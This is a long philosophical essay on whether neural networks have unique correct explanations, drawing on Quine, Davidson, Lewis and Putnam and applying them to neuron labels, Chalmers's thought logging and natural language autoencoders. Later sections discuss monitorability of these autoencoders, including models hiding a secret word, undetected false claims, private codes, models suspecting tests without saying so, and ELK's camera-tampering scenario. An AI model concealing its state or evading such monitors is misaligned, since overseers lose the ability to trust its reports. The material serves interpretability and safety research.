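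The blog's network has a third hidden unit and keeps enough information for both algorithms, so it seems reasonable to say that it implements both. In that case, there is no hidden fact about which student is right, and the students disagree only if each adds that theirs is the algorithm the network really uses. Most algorithms would fail as explanations of this network, and it is a fact about the network that these two don't, so the blog post goes too far in concluding that whether there is a true mechanism is subjective.

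Both succeed partly because the students may treat any sum of hidden units as a signal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow much more complicated combinations, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. The paper also reports 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, for a task those models could not do. The problem does not arise if mappings have to be linear, as Alice's and Bob's are. We therefore can't conclude much from an interpretation without knowing which mappings its author allowed.

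### Would stricter criteria leave one?

Méloux and colleagues think the existence of several equally good explanations may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model, but that it matters more if the goal is to understand the model. They suggest stricter criteria for explanations, such as accounting for every state of the network and giving a reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that simplicity is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it has one more node than a completely different one. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable, and compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

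Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that has learned to generalise contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. A person's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations there, so correct outputs alone are not enough. Faithfulness is then well defined and measurable.

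This standard rules out some of the explanations above. Both two-valued readings of U assign the same value to some inputs that produce different activations, so a three-valued reading would be more faithful than either. But the standard can't be used to choose between Alice and Bob, because both of their signals are calculated exactly from the hidden activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt an argument for believing in scientific theories: if an explanation predicts a network's activations layer after layer, it would be a miracle if it weren't at least roughly true. This is a good reason to believe a successful explanation, but it supports Alice and Bob equally, so it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes, so they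 could reply that Alice and Bob have each put the same ur-explanation into human terms. The ur-explanation would then be unique, but knowing this wouldn't tell us whether to call the output unit an OR gate or an AND gate.

For choosing between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a list of virtues, of which they consider simplicity, fruitfulness (success on new data) and being hard to vary the most important. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if small changes to it only lower the value of

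$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if $E$ is true and $k(E)$ is the complexity of $E$. Alice and Bob fit the data equally well, so the comparison comes down to complexity. If the basic gates are AND, OR and NOT, Bob's formula needs four gates and Alice's five. If "but not" is also a basic gate, Alice's needs only three and Bob's advantage disappears. We would first have to decide which gates are basic, perhaps by asking which concepts are most natural in David Lewis's sense.

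*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the virtues as useful but not always decisive, and explains why in general terms. Suppose we have a set of questions about a network $C$, such as what it would output if we set a certain unit to 0. The error of an explanation $e$ is its average error over these questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(C),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here $q(C)$ is the true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference. Explanations are identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error. Identifiability depends on the questions and the allowed explanations as well as the network.

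We can therefore break a tie by asking more questions or by allowing fewer explanations. Asking more questions works for the two readings of U once we include interventions. To allow fewer explanations, we could require every signal to be a single hidden unit. This excludes both Alice's account and Bob's in favour of a third, "$h_1$ or $h_2$, but not $h_3$", which also gives the right output in every row of the table. But that requirement is an assumption about what counts as a signal, and the paper recommends that researchers report such assumptions. If a tie remains, they should report all the tied explanations instead of picking one.

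### From networks to labels for neurons

It is unclear how often ties like these occur in large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits with different structures that perform the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one computation.

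*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest to repeating the exhaustive search in real language models. The models answered two-step questions. To reach the answer "Scar", for example, a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the right one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer, and in only 4 of the other 13. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between less sure and more sure after seeing some of the results.

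Someone who says "these are the neurons that make the model answer Scar" may therefore be naming one of several sufficient groups. A label for a single neuron avoids this problem because we choose the neuron before explaining it. The counts from the XOR networks also don't apply to single-neuron labels, since most of those thousands of explanations come from combining choices about several units.

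The choice of cutoff does carry over, since it also affects how many functions a neuron seems to perform. Simulation scoring is less sensitive to the cutoff than a yes-or-no test is. For U, the explanation "strongest when the inputs differ, weaker when both are 0, weakest when both are 1" would score higher than describing U as either gate.

Alice and Bob also agree that the output unit is active when exactly one input is 1. They disagree about how it combines the signals it receives, and they can call it different gates by interpreting those signals differently, as Quine's translators did with the word for "same". The same kind of disagreement can arise over a label such as "combines the signals for city and country", which depends on how we have labelled the neurons that supply those signals, but not over a label that only describes the texts on which a neuron is active.

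## Lewis's Karl: whether charity can choose between explanations

When two interpretations fit everything a person does, we usually prefer the one that makes the person right or reasonable. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis both relied on it to explain how we could understand a complete stranger. If we can use charity to choose between interpretations of a stranger's words, we might also be able to use it to choose between explanations of a network, such as Alice's and Bob's accounts of the XOR network.

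### Two interpreters

In papers from 1973 and 1974, Davidson replaced Quine's translator with a radical interpreter. A translator pairs the sentences of two languages, whereas Davidson's interpreter builds a theory of the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences would be true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the interpreter observes behaviour to find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. For example, a speaker might hold "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby.

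People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so this evidence leaves both unknown. If a speaker calls emeralds "blue", the word may mean green and the speaker may be right about emeralds, or it may mean blue and the speaker may be wrong. Davidson thought the interpreter could get started only by assuming that the speaker's beliefs were mostly sensible. He accepted that both readings of "blue" might remain possible even then, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which describe the same facts in two ways.

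Davidson wanted people's meanings to be recoverable from publicly observable movements and sounds, but Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that holding a sentence true is already a state of mind.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more to work with. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what each particle in his body is doing, his whole history, and what would have happened in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis knew that nobody could do this in practice. He imagined such an interpreter to ask how far the physical facts determine the mental ones. A researcher who has a network's weights is closer to Lewis's interpreter than to Davidson's.

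Lewis listed six principles that a correct interpretation must at least roughly satisfy. One is charity. The others require that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his actions, that he generally tries to speak truly, that fairly simple rules generate the meanings of his sentences, that his speech normally reveals his beliefs, and that his beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or ours.

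Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. Different grammars can give whole sentences the same meanings, as in Quine's rabbit example. Where no interpretation satisfies every principle, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. He wrote that a proof to the contrary would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this his credo, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it.

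### Three versions of charity

Philosophers have meant different things by charity, and the differences affect which interpretation it favors. Suppose a hunter who speaks an unknown language sees a wooden decoy on a lake, says "Brell" and shoots at it. On earlier trips the hunter said "Brell" only when there was a real duck.

If we try to make as many of the hunter's statements true as possible, we should translate "brell" as "duck-shaped thing", which is also true of the decoy. If we try to make the hunter rational, "duck" is better, because someone who wants dinner has a reason to shoot at what looks like a duck but not at a wooden decoy.

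Lewis's preferred version of charity allows for mistakes that we would have made ourselves. It requires that a common method of reasoning would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. From across a lake, we might also have taken the decoy for a duck, so "duck" is a good translation. If the hunter says "Brell" while holding the decoy and looking at its screws, the mistake is harder to excuse, and "duck-shaped thing" becomes more plausible.

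All three versions depend on the interpreter's own view of what is true or reasonable. Lewis admitted this and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply to someone who wants the interpreter to be neutral, but two interpreters with different opinions may still disagree.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued that even if we know which of a speaker's sentences are true, we may not know what any of the words refer to. For example, a world might contain only a cat called Tom, a dog called Rex and a tree called Elm, with Rex chasing Tom. We can reinterpret the language by moving every reference along by one, so that "Tom" refers to Rex, "Rex" to Elm, and "Elm" to Tom.

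| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Elm |
| "Elm" | Elm | Tom |
| "is a cat" | true of Tom | true of Rex |
| "is an animal" | true of Tom and Rex | true of Rex and Elm |
| "chases" | Rex chases Tom | relates Elm to Rex |

"Rex chases Tom" is still true, because it now says that Elm stands in the shifted relation to Rex, and Elm does. "Elm is a cat" is still false, because "Elm" now refers to Tom and the shifted predicate applies only to Rex. The same thing happens with every other sentence. If $I$ is the ordinary interpretation, $\pi$ is the shift, $a$ is a name and $F$ is a predicate, then

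$$I(a) \in I(F) \iff \pi(I(a)) \in \pi(I(F))$$

An interpreter who tries to maximise truth therefore has no reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation.

Putnam went further and argued that we can make almost any false theory true by choosing what its words refer to. For example, if Tom is a cat and Rex is a dog, "Tom is a dog and Rex is a cat" becomes true when we swap what the two names refer to and leave the predicates alone. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that this requires only that the theory be consistent and that the world contain enough things.

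We might object that "Tom" refers to the cat because the cat causes people to use the name. Putnam replied that a theory about causes consists of more words, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis thought this reply missed the point, because if reference depends on causes, a correct interpretation has to connect names with the things that actually cause their use. Making the sentence "names refer to their causes" come out true is not enough.

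### Naturalness and its limits

Lewis's own solution relied on what words refer to. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and in his reply to Putnam, he argued that some classes mark real similarities better than others, whatever anyone says or thinks. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and green things a more natural class than grue ones. Even grue things form a more natural class than most random collections. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making a speaker's sentences true with giving the words natural referents. In a world with as many things as ours, a shift like Putnam's would usually make "cat" apply to a random collection, so the ordinary interpretation would strike the better balance.

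Putnam called this talk of privileged classes "spooky". Lewis replied that physics already claims to discover such properties, including mass and charge. The classes of cats and pencils are less natural, but we can in principle define them from physical properties, and a shorter definition means a more natural class. This test works best when one class is obviously a jumble. Nobody can define two everyday concepts in terms of physics and compare the lengths of the definitions, so in practice we rely on our own sense of which is more natural.

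Naturalness also leaves Quine's example mostly unresolved. In a footnote, Lewis calls rabbit parts and rabbit stages "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents naturalness as favouring "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part". Lewis also accepted that the balance between truth and naturalness was vague and would leave some indeterminacy. Other philosophers doubt that we need perfectly natural properties, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes versions of Lewis's theories that don't use them.

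For similar reasons, we probably can't use naturalness to choose between Alice and Bob. We would have to use it to determine which logic gates are basic, but a definition of any gate in terms of physics would be very long. Naturalness also gives us no clear reason to explain the triangle neuron by sides rather than corners, since both descriptions pick out the same class of figures.

### What Karla's preferences leave open

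Lewis also required Karl's actions to make sense in light of his beliefs and desires. He and Davidson hoped that decision theory could make this requirement precise. Standard decision theory ranks options by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ethan Bolker proved, for Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, that we can represent someone's preferences with probabilities and utilities if those preferences meet certain conditions. An interpreter might then work backwards from choices to preferences, and from preferences to beliefs and desires.

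Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that this won't give a unique answer. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences determine the product of an outcome's probability and its utility, but not the two separately. Suppose Karla, the person we are interpreting, may be promoted, dismissed or left in the same job. The table gives two interpretations of Karla's attitudes.

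| | First: probability | First: utility | Second: probability | Second: utility | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No change | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

On the first interpretation, Karla thinks dismissal is the most likely outcome but doesn't mind it very much. On the second, she thinks promotion is more likely and dreads dismissal. Both interpretations imply the same preferences, including preferences about less specific news. For example, learning only that she won't be dismissed has a value of 0.5/0.5 = 1 on the first interpretation and 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 on the second. On both, it is worse than news of a promotion and better than news of no change.

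We can construct many such pairs. If $p$ and $u$ are one set of probabilities and utilities, with the utility of a certainty set to zero, another set is

$$p'(X) = p(X)\,(1 + c\,u(X)), \qquad u'(X) = \frac{u(X)}{1 + c\,u(X)}$$

where $c$ is any number for which $1 + c\,u(X)$ is positive for every $X$. In the table, $c$ is ½. Naturalness can't break this tie, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add, because neither set of probabilities is more natural than the other.

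Decision theorists have found ways to get unique probabilities, but none helps the interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory assumes preferences about acts that have the same result whatever happens, even if a meteorite kills everyone, and no real person comes close to meeting its conditions. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things Karla considers more likely, but that is what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if it is beef, but no choice we could offer her would reveal this preference.

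Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about which outcome Karla thinks more likely. Someone who denies this can say that it is indeterminate which of the two interpretations is correct. They also assume that the interpreter has to infer beliefs from preferences. Lewis's version of charity allows for other evidence. If half the people in Karla's position had been dismissed, the first interpretation would be more reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we would first need to know how Karla understood this evidence and what Karla believed beforehand. That seems right if charity is all we have. But Lewis's interpreter can also examine Karla's brain, which might contain something that distinguishes how likely an outcome seems to Karla from how much it matters.

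### Applying charity to a neuron

A single neuron has no beliefs or preferences, so we can't choose an explanation by asking which one makes the neuron rational. We can try to maximise truth if we treat activity as a claim that the label applies to a text and inactivity as a denial. We would then prefer the label that makes these claims and denials true most often.

Take the imaginary neuron that responds to "1918" both as a year and as a weight. Suppose that in 1,000 texts it is active on 80 that mention such a year and 20 that mention such a weight. The other 900 contain no years or four-digit numbers.

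| Label | Right when active | Right on all texts |
|---|---|---|
| "Years" | 80% | 98% |
| "Four-digit numbers beginning with 1" | 100% | 100% |
| "Any text" | 100% | 10% |

We have to count the texts that don't activate the neuron, or the empty label "any text" would do as well as the best one. With those texts counted, charity favours "four-digit numbers beginning with 1", and so would a simulation score. The two measures can rank imperfect labels differently, because a simulation score also depends on how strong the activations are. But labels that imply the same thing about every text, such as "three sides" and "three corners", tie on both.

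This argument doesn't cover the version of charity that excuses mistakes we would have made ourselves. A language model such as GPT-2 processes text from left to right. When it gets to "1918" in "the sign said 1918 kilograms", it hasn't reached "kilograms", and a person who had read only that far might also guess that 1918 was a year. In "the crate weighed 1918 kilograms", the word "weighed" already makes a year unlikely. If the neuron were active in the first sentence but not the second, we might prefer "years" and excuse the mistake, even though "years" would not have the highest score.

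Someone who relies on scores could change the label to "numbers that could be years, given the text so far". They could then predict the activity in the first sentence without calling it a mistake. As with the frog and the pellet, we could call the activity an error only if we had a reason to think that the neuron's job is to detect actual years.

It is also unclear whose mistake we would be excusing. Lewis compares Karl's reasoning from evidence with ours, but a neuron only combines the numbers that reach it. The excuse makes more sense for the part of the model that produced those numbers. Either way, excusing mistakes doesn't help with the triangle neuron, because we could excuse the same mistakes under "three sides" and "three corners".

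### Charity that researchers don't announce

Neuron researchers often treat a neuron as more consistent, or more like us, than the evidence shows, for example by writing an explanation from only its strongest activations. This is a reasonable way to find a first hypothesis. It is also reasonable for a final label if the label is explicitly limited to strong activations, or if tests show that weaker ones hardly affect the output. Such tests are necessary because Oikarinen and Weng found that weaker activations mattered in image classifiers.

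Another habit is to dismiss unexpected activations as noise. If we had done this with the "days of the week" neuron's response to "Google", we would have kept a wrong label. With a person, we excuse a mistake more readily if we can explain it. For a neuron, we would want evidence that doesn't depend on the label, for example that the activity made the model's predictions worse during training. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said he had posed his problem in "an unduly individualistic way", by considering Karl apart from others of his kind. We could avoid doing the same with a neuron by looking for similar neurons in copies of the model trained from different initializations. If they all responded to years but only one responded to weights, the response to weights would more plausibly be an accident.

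Researchers also tend to prefer tidy labels. Lewis wanted simple and uniform rules for Karl's language, which makes sense because people have to learn a language from a limited number of examples. But training doesn't require each neuron to respond to a tidy category, as Bricken and colleagues' toy model showed. It is still reasonable to test a tidy label first. If two labels make the same predictions, we can choose the tidier one because it is easier to use. If the untidy label predicts the neuron's activity better on new text, though, its untidiness is not a good reason to reject it.

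*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks contain explanations. It also explicitly makes a broader assumption, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which it presents as a conjecture that must hold if this kind of research is to succeed. Researchers may therefore have good reason to proceed as if the conjecture were true, but that isn't evidence that a particular neuron has an explanation we would find tidy.

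### Interpreting the whole system

An interpreter applying charity has more evidence to use with a whole system, which can act and combine information. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts Lewis's problem to AI by asking how to determine a system's beliefs and goals from its computational states and relevant facts about its environment. He thinks a list of active concepts isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

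Chalmers proposes thought logging, which would record a system's most important beliefs, goals and similar states over time. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. Lewis's exercise is imaginary for people but partly practical for AI, because we can know nearly all of an AI system's computational states. Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI has a mind by using "goal" and "representation" in a broad sense that applies even to a thermostat.

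One of his examples shows the advantage of studying a whole system. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers changed the activity for a black piece on a certain square to that for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. This supports the interpretation that the activity represented the piece, because that interpretation explains both the network's moves and what caused the activity.

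Yet Karla's problem can return at this level. Suppose an AI system avoids a risky action. It may represent failure as likely and fairly bad, or as unlikely and terrible. If it computes probability and value separately, we could change one and see whether its predictions change or only its choices. If it computes only their product, both interpretations may fit every activation and the result of every intervention. Chalmers says that theories that explain content by how a system uses its states often leave indeterminacies. Theories based on the information states carry seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, so he sees a case for combining the two kinds of theory.

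Some evidence may also lie outside the system. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that what an AI system's states represent depends on its environment and on society, not on the details of its computation. Chalmers discusses Putnam's example of a planet where a different substance looks and behaves like water. Many philosophers think people there would mean something different by "water", even if they were just like us inside. If the same is true of AI, two networks with identical weights could represent different things. Experiments on the networks alone would not reveal the difference, but the history of their training data might.

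*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), argues that indeterminacy threatens thought logging. If a system's beliefs and goals are whatever best rationalises its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may do this equally well. There may then be no unique sequence of thoughts to record, and the log would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we should either give up this account or find stricter constraints that pick out one set of beliefs and goals.

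The objection is most serious for what Byrne calls interpretivism, the view that people believe exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge them to believe. Chalmers doesn't have to accept that view, since a log could also draw on internal mechanisms, training history and the environment. This extra evidence would rule out some interpretations, but nobody has shown that it would always leave only one. The abstract also doesn't give two rival logs for a real system, so we don't know how common such ties would be.

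A log could still record what the remaining interpretations have in common. For Karla, we could record that promotion is better than no change and no change is better than dismissal, and leave the probability of dismissal blank. That would be enough to predict Karla's choices. But if Karla told us that dismissal was unlikely, we would need the missing probability to know whether Karla was being honest.

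## Natural language autoencoders: when explainer and scorer share concepts

Chalmers's thought log would need a way to turn a model's internal states into sentences. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, does something like this and also scores its own sentences without human help. The part that writes the sentences and the part that scores them start from the same model and train together, so a sentence can score well because both parts use words in the same way, even if a person would understand it differently.

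### From a vector to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. An NLA explains a whole activation vector, the list of numbers in the residual stream at one token, instead of a single neuron. One part, the activation verbalizer, receives the vector in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The other part, the activation reconstructor, reads only these passages and outputs a vector. Training minimises the distance between the two vectors:

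$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer $AV$ writes, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average vector $\bar h$ and 1 for a perfect one. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

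The researchers point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the vector. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. Training on the summaries alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and their style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted to the end of training.

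### What the text gets right, and what it invents

An NLA's text can reveal things that affect what the model does. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model was about to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and when the added vector was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

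In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's text had mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers evidence against text inversion, its name for the objection that the verbalizer just guesses the prompt and comments on that. It used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word. The same prompt led to three different explanations, so the differences must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word for most such models by explaining the difference between their activations and the original model's.

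But NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers recommend reading for themes and confirming important findings by other methods. They also warn that the verbalizer might infer information the vector doesn't contain, and that some information in a vector may be impossible to put into words.

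### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards text for picking out a vector, whether or not the text describes it correctly. They imagine an explanation that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting the interpretation, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, would hardly change the score.

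Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the reconstructor in a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B could tell true text from false. The reconstructor ranked the NLA's text for a conversation above its text for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the other text was identical except for one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one such pair, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright".

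Geometry explains most of this. The reconstruction from the original text was already about 22 degrees away from the true vector. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error $\theta'$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta' = \cos 22^\circ \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for false claims was also 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim the same increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

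The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original text was true, which it often isn't. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar weakness in a released NLA for the same model. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably worsened the reconstruction when they were made false. That figure is a lower bound, because the test could miss claims that the reconstruction depended on.

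Both experiments concern claims about the input, which we can check by reading it, but claims about the model's own state are harder to check. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, NLA text mentioned testing less often or no more often. They concluded that NLAs can detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The two explanations are input-separable, since a real user can write an artificial-looking prompt and a test can look realistic, but we can't tell which is right from a good reconstruction.

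The two parts of an NLA can also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on made-up stories and market scenes, so the facts behind every vector were known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. In one run, the coded word stood for a fact the model hadn't yet read, so the vector couldn't have contained it. Anthropic's NLAs showed little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

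### Shared concepts in neuron labels

Ordinary neuron labels are less likely to contain a private code, because the explainer and simulator usually aren't trained together. But both learned language from similar text, so the simulator tends to apply words to the same cases as the explainer does. The explainer can also propose only concepts it can put into words, and a person checking a label is likely to accept it if it sounds familiar. The result is shared-ontology bias, a tendency to find only concepts that the explainer, simulator and human reader already share.

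Suppose a neuron is active on both apologies and polite refusals, and the explainer labels it "apologies". Given this label, the simulator predicts activation on refusals too, but a person who reads the label literally predicts it only on apologies. The table gives one activation for each text.

| | "Sorry I'm late" | "We are unable to offer a refund" | "The train leaves at six" | "She painted the fence" | Score |
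|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulator's prediction from "apologies" | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Person's prediction from "apologies" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The label scores perfectly but would mislead someone who used it to monitor a model. A shuffled-explanation control wouldn't reveal the problem, because another neuron's label would score much worse. Asking people to make the predictions would reveal it.

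That remedy fails if people share the simulator's concepts. Suppose the neuron responds to an unnamed category that mostly overlaps with apologies. The explanation "apologies" might score 0.85, and everyone might dismiss the remaining activity as noise because nobody thought of the better category. Lewis preferred natural concepts, but a familiar concept may not mark a real similarity.

Scoring can still reveal some errors when the explainer and simulator share concepts, because the simulated activations are compared with real ones from the model under study. If a neuron labelled "apologies" were also strongly active on recipes, the label would give the simulator no basis for predicting this, and a sample that included recipes would lower the score. If no familiar phrase even roughly described a neuron, every label would score badly. That may be one reason most GPT-2 XL explanations scored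 poorly, although polysemantic neurons or a weak explainer could produce the same result.

### A reporter that predicts what people would say

A similar problem arises when we train a model to answer questions about what another model represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond. To predict the picture correctly in these cases, the network must in some way represent the tampering.

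We could train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the first network's internal state. We would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- A direct translator finds what the first network represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

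The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training, so their loss is the same. After a successful deception, the direct translator would answer no and the human simulator would answer yes. If the people who supplied the training answers sometimes made mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistakes.

Translation is difficult because the network may divide the world up differently from how people do. A person might think of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", while the network might represent what is at each point in space. The translator would have to search those points for the diamond and convert its position into one of our categories. Ontology identification means finding the parts of a model's representation that correspond to our concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, from the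 Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The two reporters are input-separable, but people don't know the right answer in the cases that separate them. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change when the first network's state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter treats the state as a random number and uses it to pick a story consistent with the video. Its answers would vary with the state without reporting what the state represents. We could change the network's representation of tampering and see whether the answer changed to match, but we would first have to know which part of the state represents tampering.

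An NLA's first round of training resembles the human simulator's because it uses Claude's guesses, based only on the text, about what a model would be thinking. Reconstruction then requires the NLA's explanations to contain information about the real vector, while the human simulator's answers don't have to. But the trademark example shows that explanations can meet this requirement and still include false claims.

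### Alien contents and new words

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that our language may lack the right explanation, which we have so far assumed it contains. They imagine an AI that searches medical records, weather data and other sources to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It might identify a factor that none of our words or phrases picks out, but we would still know that it was sorting things into categories. A map-making AI that kept redesigning its maps, however, might eventually represent the world in a form that we couldn't recognise as a map.

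A follower of Quine or Davidson could reply that the methods of radical translation will always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever disagree, because we may have no category that matches the AI's, and because an AI may lack the beliefs and desires on which those methods rely. An AI's use of our words doesn't show that we can translate it either, since it might use them to express contents of its own.

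They add that an AI's words or states might get their content in an unfamiliar way. For example, the meaning of "snow is white" for GPT-3, an early language model, might depend partly on how the web archive that supplied its training text collected pages. A theory of what gives something its content, such as those about the frog's cell, is called a metasemantics.

This can't mean that every relation gives a thing content. Someone might claim that a pet rock means it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. Cappelen and Dever reply that we need a reason to think such a relation gives the rock content. They say we can look for one in what contents are for, such as guiding action or passing on information. Their argument shows that alien contents are possible, but it doesn't show that any neuron has them.

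If we did find such contents, we could look for the closest concept of our own or try to learn the new one. We could easily define "gloobish" as "whatever the AI detects when its red light flashes", but that would teach us nothing about what the AI detects. Labelling a neuron "whatever activates this neuron" would be just as uninformative, although the label would always be true.

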